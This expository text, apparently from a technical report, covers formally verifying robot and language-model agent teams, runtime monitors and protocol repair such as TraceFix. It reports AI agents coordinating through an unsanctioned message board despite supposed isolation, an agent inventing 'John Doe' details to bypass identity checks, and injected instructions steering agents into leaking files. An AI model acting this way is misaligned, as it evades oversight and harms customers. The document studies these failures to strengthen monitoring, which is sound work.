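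Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that for one class of models the cutoff is the number of different robots that the property mentions. The cutoff is two for "whenever robot i has halted, it knows that robot j is in the goal region". The proof shows that two robots can do anything alone that they can do in a large swarm, because the other robots' separate actions never affect them. They can also do anything in a large swarm that they can do alone, because the additional robots can copy the first robot's moves.

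In their example, every robot runs along its own track and has to stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Its position sensor may be wrong by one, so it stops when the reading is 3 or more. The checker took less than 0.1 seconds to verify the property above for two robots, which proves it for any number of them. Without the cutoff, MCMAS hadn't finished building the model for 90 robots after an hour.

The method covers only a narrow class of models. Every action belongs either to one robot alone or to all robots together, so one robot can't block another. The copying argument shows that if one robot can reach some place, two robots can be there at the same time, so none of these models can include a working lock for the damaged floor. The robots may also stand idle forever, so the method can't prove that they will eventually reach a goal they haven't reached at the start, such as the rescue goal F *out*.

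Outside such restricted classes, the problem is undecidable in general. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) considers an unknown number of agents built from a set of templates. Its method can check whether two agents are ever in a restricted area at once, which is what needs checking on the floor, but it covers only safety properties.

A cutoff also assumes that the copies stay identical. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a study of one swarm algorithm in which a robot that partly failed caused more trouble than one that failed completely. The modeller should therefore include likely faults, such as losing the ability to move while still sending signals, in the description that all the copies share, so that every robot in the model can develop them.

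### Counting robots and merging states

Identical robots make the check easier even if their number is fixed. If the rules treat all robots alike and the goal doesn't single out any of them, only the number of robots in each state matters. Ten identical robots with ten states each then have 92,378 combined states instead of 10 billion. If the property concerns every pair of robots, checking one pair is enough because of symmetry, even though a swarm of 90 robots has 8,010 ordered pairs.

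Abstraction merges states whose differences don't affect the property. For the limit on the damaged floor, fifty positions for Carrier might shrink to "on the floor", "at the edge" and "elsewhere". To keep a positive result reliable, the modeller gives outsiders every move they had in any of the merged states, but the team only the moves it had in all of them. A negative result may then be a false alarm, caused by a run the real robots and their surroundings could never produce.

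### Choosing a method

If the whole model fits in the checker, as it does for the three rescue robots and their four facts, there is no reason to divide the check. The undivided check can show that the team cannot achieve its goal, whereas most of the methods here can only fail to find a proof that it can.

| Situation | Method to try first | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of identical robots | count the robots in each state | the property is false |
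| Unknown number of identical robots that can't block one another | cutoff | the property is false for a team of the cutoff size |
| Large mixed team whose goal sets only minimum numbers | split the formula and the team | try another split or the undivided team |
| Different robots that exchange only a few kinds of message | assume-guarantee contracts | revise the assumptions |
| Many details that don't affect the property | abstraction | test whether the real system can produce the failing run |

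A verifier can also combine these methods. It might reduce twenty identical search robots to counts, summarise their behaviour in one contract, and check Lifter and Carrier against that contract. If the contracts between Lifter and Carrier keep failing or become as complicated as the robots, the verifier can check the two as a single agent and leave the rest of the team divided.

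## Checking the programs and the running team

A robot acts on its program, which may do things that the model leaves out. Lifter would pass the checks on the team's capabilities even with its careless rule "lift whenever *found* holds", because those checks don't cover the rule. The programs therefore need a separate check. Someone also has to monitor the team while it works, since the site may not match the model either.

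### Programs with explicit beliefs and goals

Some agents run programs that store beliefs, goals and plans as separate items. Such programs can be written in languages such as Gwendolen and GOAL. A belief is a statement the program treats as true, and a goal is one it tries to make true. A plan is a rule for pursuing a goal when certain beliefs hold. Carrier's program might contain the plan "if the goal is *out* and the beliefs include *clear* and *corridor*, carry". Because the plans are explicit, a checker can work out every choice the program could make.

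One way to check an agent's program is to run it inside the checker. Java Pathfinder runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine and explores all its possible behaviours, and Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF) extends it to agents with beliefs and goals (*Safe-ROS*, 2025). AJPF checks the code that the agent will actually run, but does so before the mission, so it doesn't slow the agent down (*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, 2026).

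The check can be very slow. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite a comparison in which AJPF needed nine hours for a property that another checker, SPIN, verified in 65 seconds. Their method takes a program written in vGOAL, an extension of GOAL, and translates it into a model that a fast existing checker can verify. Each state of the model consists of all the agents' current beliefs and goals. They prove that the model and the program behave alike, so results about one also hold for the other.

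They tested the method on three mobile robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station. The robots compete for permission to enter each location, and any action can fail. With one delivery per robot, the model had as few as 1,799 states, and building and checking it took about a minute and a half. With three deliveries per robot, it had 45,743 states, about 25 times as many, and took more than seven hours, almost 290 times as long. Most of that time went into building the model.

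Yang and Holvoet also describe a quicker search for errors. It checks each robot alone, then checks the team with one delivery per robot for all eight combinations of pick-up stations. This took 25 minutes for the seven-hour case. The search can miss errors in the full program, such as one that occurs when a robot starts its second delivery while another is still on its first.

The timings cover two properties, that every run is safe and that at least one error-free run completes all the deliveries. Because one such run is enough for the second property, robots that usually get stuck could still pass. The formula printed for one of the two checkers is weaker still, because it can hold even if every route to the last delivery passes through an error.

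### Correct choices based on wrong beliefs

As with the searching and lifting robots, this kind of check shows that the program chooses correctly given its beliefs, but doesn't show that those beliefs are true. In the vGOAL example, a robot's location counts as safe if the robot believes it is somewhere other than position 9. If the robot is at position 9 but its navigation system reports a different position, the safety property still holds.

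For Carrier, the checker could prove

G(Carrier carries → Carrier believes *corridor*)

but this says nothing about the actual corridor. If Carrier's camera mistakes one blocked corridor in fifty for an open one, a program that passes the check will still drive into one blocked corridor in fifty. Only trials of the sensors can show how often a belief is wrong.

The result still narrows the search for faults. If Carrier drives into rubble after its program has passed, the cause is probably in its sensors, its motors or the messages it received.

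### Language models as unconstrained choosers

An agent built on a language model has no list of plans for a checker to go through. Its choice of action depends on billions of numbers inside the model and on all the text it has received. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A checker can group situations in which a vGOAL agent has the same beliefs, but nobody has a reliable way to group texts that lead a language model to the same action. The same text can also lead to different actions, because the model usually generates words partly at random.

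The alternative is to verify the protocol around the language model instead of the model itself. The protocol lists what the agent may do at each point. After examining a beam, for example, Lifter may report "clear", try again or ask for help. The checker explores all three every time, however unlikely one may be, just as ATL considers every action an outsider could take. If the protocol passes, it works with any language model that keeps to the listed actions, so a new version of the model doesn't require a new proof.

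With this approach, the check can't establish that Lifter eventually reports "clear", because an unconstrained chooser may try again forever. The check may also reject a protocol because of a choice no sensible model would make. The proof holds only if the agent keeps to the listed actions, so something has to block any others.

### Generating and repairing a protocol

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, use this approach for teams of language-model agents. Their system, also called TraceFix, works in five steps:

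1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes a topology. This lists the agents, the shared resources with their locks or counters, and the one-way message channels, with the labels that messages on each channel may carry.
2. The same model writes a protocol for each agent in PlusCal, a language that resembles pseudocode. The agent sends and receives messages, takes and releases locks, and makes choices written as "either … or".
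3. A program translates the protocol into TLA+, a specification language for systems whose parts run at the same time. The checker TLC then explores every choice and every order in which the agents could act.
4. If TLC finds a fault, the language model receives the counterexample and revises the PlusCal code. It leaves the topology alone. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until TLC finds no more faults.
5. Each agent's part of the protocol goes into its prompt. While the agents run, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the topology doesn't allow.

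TLC checks mainly for four faults: two agents holding the same lock, a deadlock, a lock that an agent never released, and messages left unread at the end. To keep the search finite, each channel can hold at most three messages by default. TLC reports any run that would exceed this limit as a violation.

One of the test tasks is to write a long survey paper. Four researchers each write a section, a data analyst makes their figures, a reviewer comments, and an editor assembles the paper. In the first version of the protocol, the analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped. TLC returned a 97-step counterexample. In it, the reviewer asks the fourth researcher for a revision, and the researcher sends the analyst new data, but the analyst has already stopped. The researcher waits for figures, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer.

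In the repaired protocol, the analyst accepts requests in any order and records which researchers have finished, instead of counting to four. The reviewer needed a similar repair. TLC then searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

The rescue team could fail in the same way. If Scout sends the person's position once and shuts down, and the rubble then shifts, Lifter may ask for a new position and wait forever. A test in which the rubble stays still wouldn't reveal this.

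Xia and colleagues tested the system on 48 tasks with three to seven agents, using protocols written by Claude Opus 4.6. TLC passed 62.5 per cent of the protocols at the first attempt and the rest after one to four repairs. Only four of the sixteen hardest tasks passed at the first attempt, but all nine tasks that used locks and no messages did, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known solution. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. In seven of these, an agent had committed to waiting for one message when a different one might arrive. In six, an agent that the others depended on had stopped too early.

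Five other repairs, made after searches ran out of time, allowed fewer messages in each channel or simplified how the agents retry. Xia and colleagues warn that simplifying can remove behaviour that the task needs. If it does, the protocol passes the check but describes a slightly different task.

TraceFix does not check whether the agents do the task correctly or whether they are sure to finish. Xia and colleagues deliberately did not require guaranteed termination, because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a paper. A rescue protocol could therefore pass even if Carrier brings out an empty stretcher or Lifter keeps lifting forever.

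### How the protocols worked in practice

Xia and colleagues then ran the tasks with real language models in simulated environments. They compared four ways of running the team, using two models, three levels of deliberately introduced faults and three repetitions, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table gives the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs in each row. In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.

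| How the team ran | Average completion | Runs that met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| verified protocol with monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| verified protocol in the prompts only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| mediator that handles all messages and locks | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| shared chat room, no protocol | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The monitored teams could still deadlock because the monitor checks where a message goes but not whether it comes at the right point in the protocol. For example, an agent may take two permitted locks in the wrong order. Xia and colleagues suggest recording each agent's current step so that the monitor can check this too.

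A separate test on 15 tasks measured how much the verification itself helped, which the table doesn't show because three of its four rows use verified protocols. The test compared protocols that had passed TLC with versions that had failed, using the same monitor for both. Over 270 runs, verification reduced the share of runs with deadlock or livelock from 31.1 to 14.1 per cent and raised average completion from 72.6 to 82.1 per cent. The difference was largest when the experimenters introduced faults.

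With the weaker model, gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points for the teams with a monitor or mediator, and by 30 to 36 for the other two. Newer and larger models may therefore gain less from enforcement than the tested models did.

The proofs also assume that the agents communicate only through the channels in the topology. This assumption needs checking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes those agents as supposedly isolated. A verifier should list everything that one agent can change and another can read, including shared files and logs. Each item should then be either modeled as a channel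 or closed to the agents.

### Acting on outdated information

A language model may take seconds or minutes to decide what to do, and the situation can change in the meantime. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and starts preparing a flight booking. Before it finishes, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June, even though no component has failed.

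In the rescue, Carrier might read in the shared record that the corridor is clear, then take eight seconds to choose its next action while Lifter drops more rubble there. A protocol that locks the record only during each read or write can pass TraceFix's checks and still allow this.

Khan formalises three related faults. An agent may plan to use a tool that is no longer available when it acts. It may rely on a result that another agent later withdraws. Or its outside effects, such as payments, may happen in a different order from the decisions behind them. Khan also reproduced a case in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which an update to shared data silently disappeared.

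A system can prevent outdated decisions by locking the data from the moment an agent reads it until it writes. This makes other agents wait, and in Khan's tests locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with one model and 2.3 times with another. The system can instead check just before writing whether the data have changed, and make the agent start again if they have. This added about 8 per cent to token use on one type of task and had no clear effect on the others. Giving the agent a consistent copy of the data isn't enough, because the copy can go out of date while the agent is thinking.

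In Khan's tests, outdated decisions occurred in 1, 35 or 100 per cent of sessions, depending on the type of task. Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce those results, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in practice. Khan also proved, using a proof checker, that the detector finds exactly the faults that the formal definitions describe. The proofs assume that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. When it doesn't, Khan claims only that the detector is a screen, which may miss cases.

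### Checking messages in transit

Agents from different developers may not share a prompt or a program, but a verifier can still check the messages they send one another. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* uses a small program to check each message between two agents against the protocol's rules before delivering it. If a message breaks a rule, for example by making an offer after the deadline, the program returns it to the sender with an explanation. If a message is allowed but looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one, the program delivers it with a note attached.

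Bargaining tests with two small Llama models ran 30 trials for each condition. Every pair of agents reached agreement when they used a structured protocol, with or without the message checks. The checks made the results more consistent, but they raised average deal quality for only one of the models, from 75.8 to 78.2 per cent of the best possible total. In another task, three agents had to agree on who does what. They succeeded in one of 24 attempts, and the checks were never tried on it. The agents were bargaining for themselves, so the results may not apply to a team with a common goal.

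A separate auction test in the same paper shows a limit of such checks. The auction's rules make it best for every bidder to bid what the item is worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one, although the item went to the right bidder every time. A checker can accept all of these bids as valid messages because it has no access to an agent's private valuation. Similarly, it would accept a correctly formatted "the corridor is clear" even when the corridor is blocked.

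### What a monitor can detect

A monitor checks a single run against a formula as the run happens. Unlike a model checker, it can't find faults in runs that don't occur, but it needs no model of how the agents make decisions.

Dantas and colleagues use a version of LTL for finite sequences to judge the plans of language-model agents. In this version, F *out* is false if the sequence ends with the person still inside. This works for a complete plan or a finished run, but during a run it may be too early to tell whether the formula is true.

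| Requirement | When a monitor can confirm it | When a monitor can report a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is never overloaded | at the end of the mission | at the first overload |
| The person eventually gets out | when the person is outside | at the end of the mission |
| The person gets out within 25 minutes | when the person is outside | at minute 25 |
| Lifter eventually reports any fault | at the end of the mission | at the end of the mission |
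| Lifter reports any fault within ten seconds | at the end of the mission | ten seconds after an unreported fault |

Deadlines make requirements easier to monitor. "Lifter eventually reports any fault" is a reasonable formula for a model checker, but a monitor can't detect a violation of it during the mission, because the report might still come. For the same reason, a monitor can flag a possible livelock from the messages alone but can't confirm it.

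The monitor's accuracy also depends on what it can observe. If it reads *corridor* from Carrier's beliefs, it will repeat Carrier's mistakes, so a safety monitor should have its own sensor where possible.

Many tools for language-model agents examine only one action at a time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because an instruction hidden in an email or web page can lead an agent through a harmful sequence of individually ordinary actions. Reading a confidential file may be fine, and so may sending an email, but sending the email after reading the file may not be. A monitor can enforce this by remembering that the agent has read the file:

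G(read *confidential* → G ¬send)

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety for these agents. It cut unsafe actions by about 65 per cent in one study of household agents. But they find that existing guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

### Blocking an action and completing the task

Like a shield, a monitor can block unsafe actions before they happen. The agent then has to find another way to do the job. In the TraceFix experiments, the mediator had the fewest deadlocks, but fewer than half of its runs met every objective. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

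*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how blocking affects single agents that handle customer requests. It used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, each with rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. In one condition, the agent acted directly. In another, it planned first, and a verifier, which was the same language model with a copy of the rules, accepted or rejected each proposed action. The table gives the percentage of all tasks that the agents completed and the percentage they completed without breaking a rule.

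| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The study is known for finding that agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even with up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions blocked. The 94 per cent comes from one model on the retail tasks. Safe completion was already close to zero without blocking, so blocking mostly failed to improve the results rather than ruining them. The agents with a planner and verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

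The two percentages also measure different things, actions and whole tasks. One unsafe action makes a task unsafe. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions and the verifier independently stops each with probability 0.94, it stops all ten only about 54 per cent of the time.

Many of the violations involved invented details. In one run without a verifier, a customer didn't want to give identifying information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted this, and the agent completed the task without verifying who the customer was. Sah and colleagues found that a verifier that only reads text has trouble distinguishing details the customer gave from ones the agent made up. They propose an ordinary program that accepts an identifier only if it appeared in an earlier result, but they didn't test one.

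The agents also rarely recovered from a rejection, going on to complete the task in only about 5 to 21 per cent of cases. In one successful case, the verifier blocked a flight change because the agent hadn't checked the customer's identity, and the agent then asked for a passport number. A rejection that names the missing step seems more useful than a plain refusal, but the agents often failed even when they were told which rule they had broken.

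Nobody has replicated this study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its evidence as very low. It used two fairly small models, and larger ones may recover better. It also didn't test teams, where a blocked agent may keep others waiting. Anyone who adds a monitor to a team should therefore measure how many missions the team completes safely, as well as how many actions the monitor blocks.

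### When to change the plan

A monitor can often detect that a mission is in trouble before the mission breaks any rule. Suppose the roof will hold for 25 minutes. Lifting, sweeping and carrying take 15 minutes in total and can't begin until the search ends, so Lifter has to start by minute 10. A monitor that checks only the deadline reports a failure at minute 25, but one that also accounts for how long the actions take can raise the alarm at minute 10 if Scout is still searching.

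For a more general test, the monitor can store the set of winning states from the backwards algorithm for ATL. If the current state isn't in the set, no new plan can guarantee success, and the team needs help or a safe way to stop. If the state is in the set but differs from what the plan predicted, the monitor should check whether the conditions required for the remaining steps still hold. This assumes the monitor can observe the whole state. If several states fit its observations, it should check them all.

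If an aftershock drops rubble in the corridor after the sweep, Carrier has to sweep again because carrying requires a clear corridor. An aftershock that blocks the car park also changes the state, but the plan can stay the same because no remaining step depends on the car park. Replanning after every surprise would waste time, and each change of plan adds a risk that the robots will follow different plans.

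To reduce that risk, each plan can have a number, and robots can include their plan's number in every message about a joint action. If Carrier receives a message with the number of a newer plan than its own, it waits until it has that plan. A lost message then causes a delay instead of a clash, as long as Carrier can wait safely.

### When a member drops out

The team first has to notice that a member has gone. If each robot sends a signal every second and messages take at most three seconds to arrive, more than four seconds of silence means that the robot or its radio has failed. The others can't tell which, so they should allow for a robot that is still moving but can't communicate. If there is no limit on how long messages can take, even a long silence doesn't prove that anything has failed.

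The next step is to repeat the capability check without the missing robot, starting from the current state instead of the original one. Scout and Lifter were essential at the start, but once the person is free, the team needs neither. If Carrier fails before sweeping, Sweeper and Porter can replace it together. If it fails after sweeping, Porter alone is enough, unless Carrier is blocking the corridor.

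The remaining robots may also be waiting for a message that the missing one will never send, so every wait in the protocol should have a second branch for the case where the sender has gone. The verifier can test these branches with the same outside player that switches robots off in the safety check. The deadlocks that TLC found in the TraceFix protocols show that an agent that leaves on purpose can cause the same problem. A robot should therefore sign off only after every agent that may still need it has reported that it is finished.

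A robot that regains contact may also cause problems if its program continues from where it stopped. If Lifter's radio returns after ten minutes and Lifter resumes the old plan, it may lift again and drop rubble on the corridor Porter is using. Lifter should stay still until it has received and confirmed the current plan.
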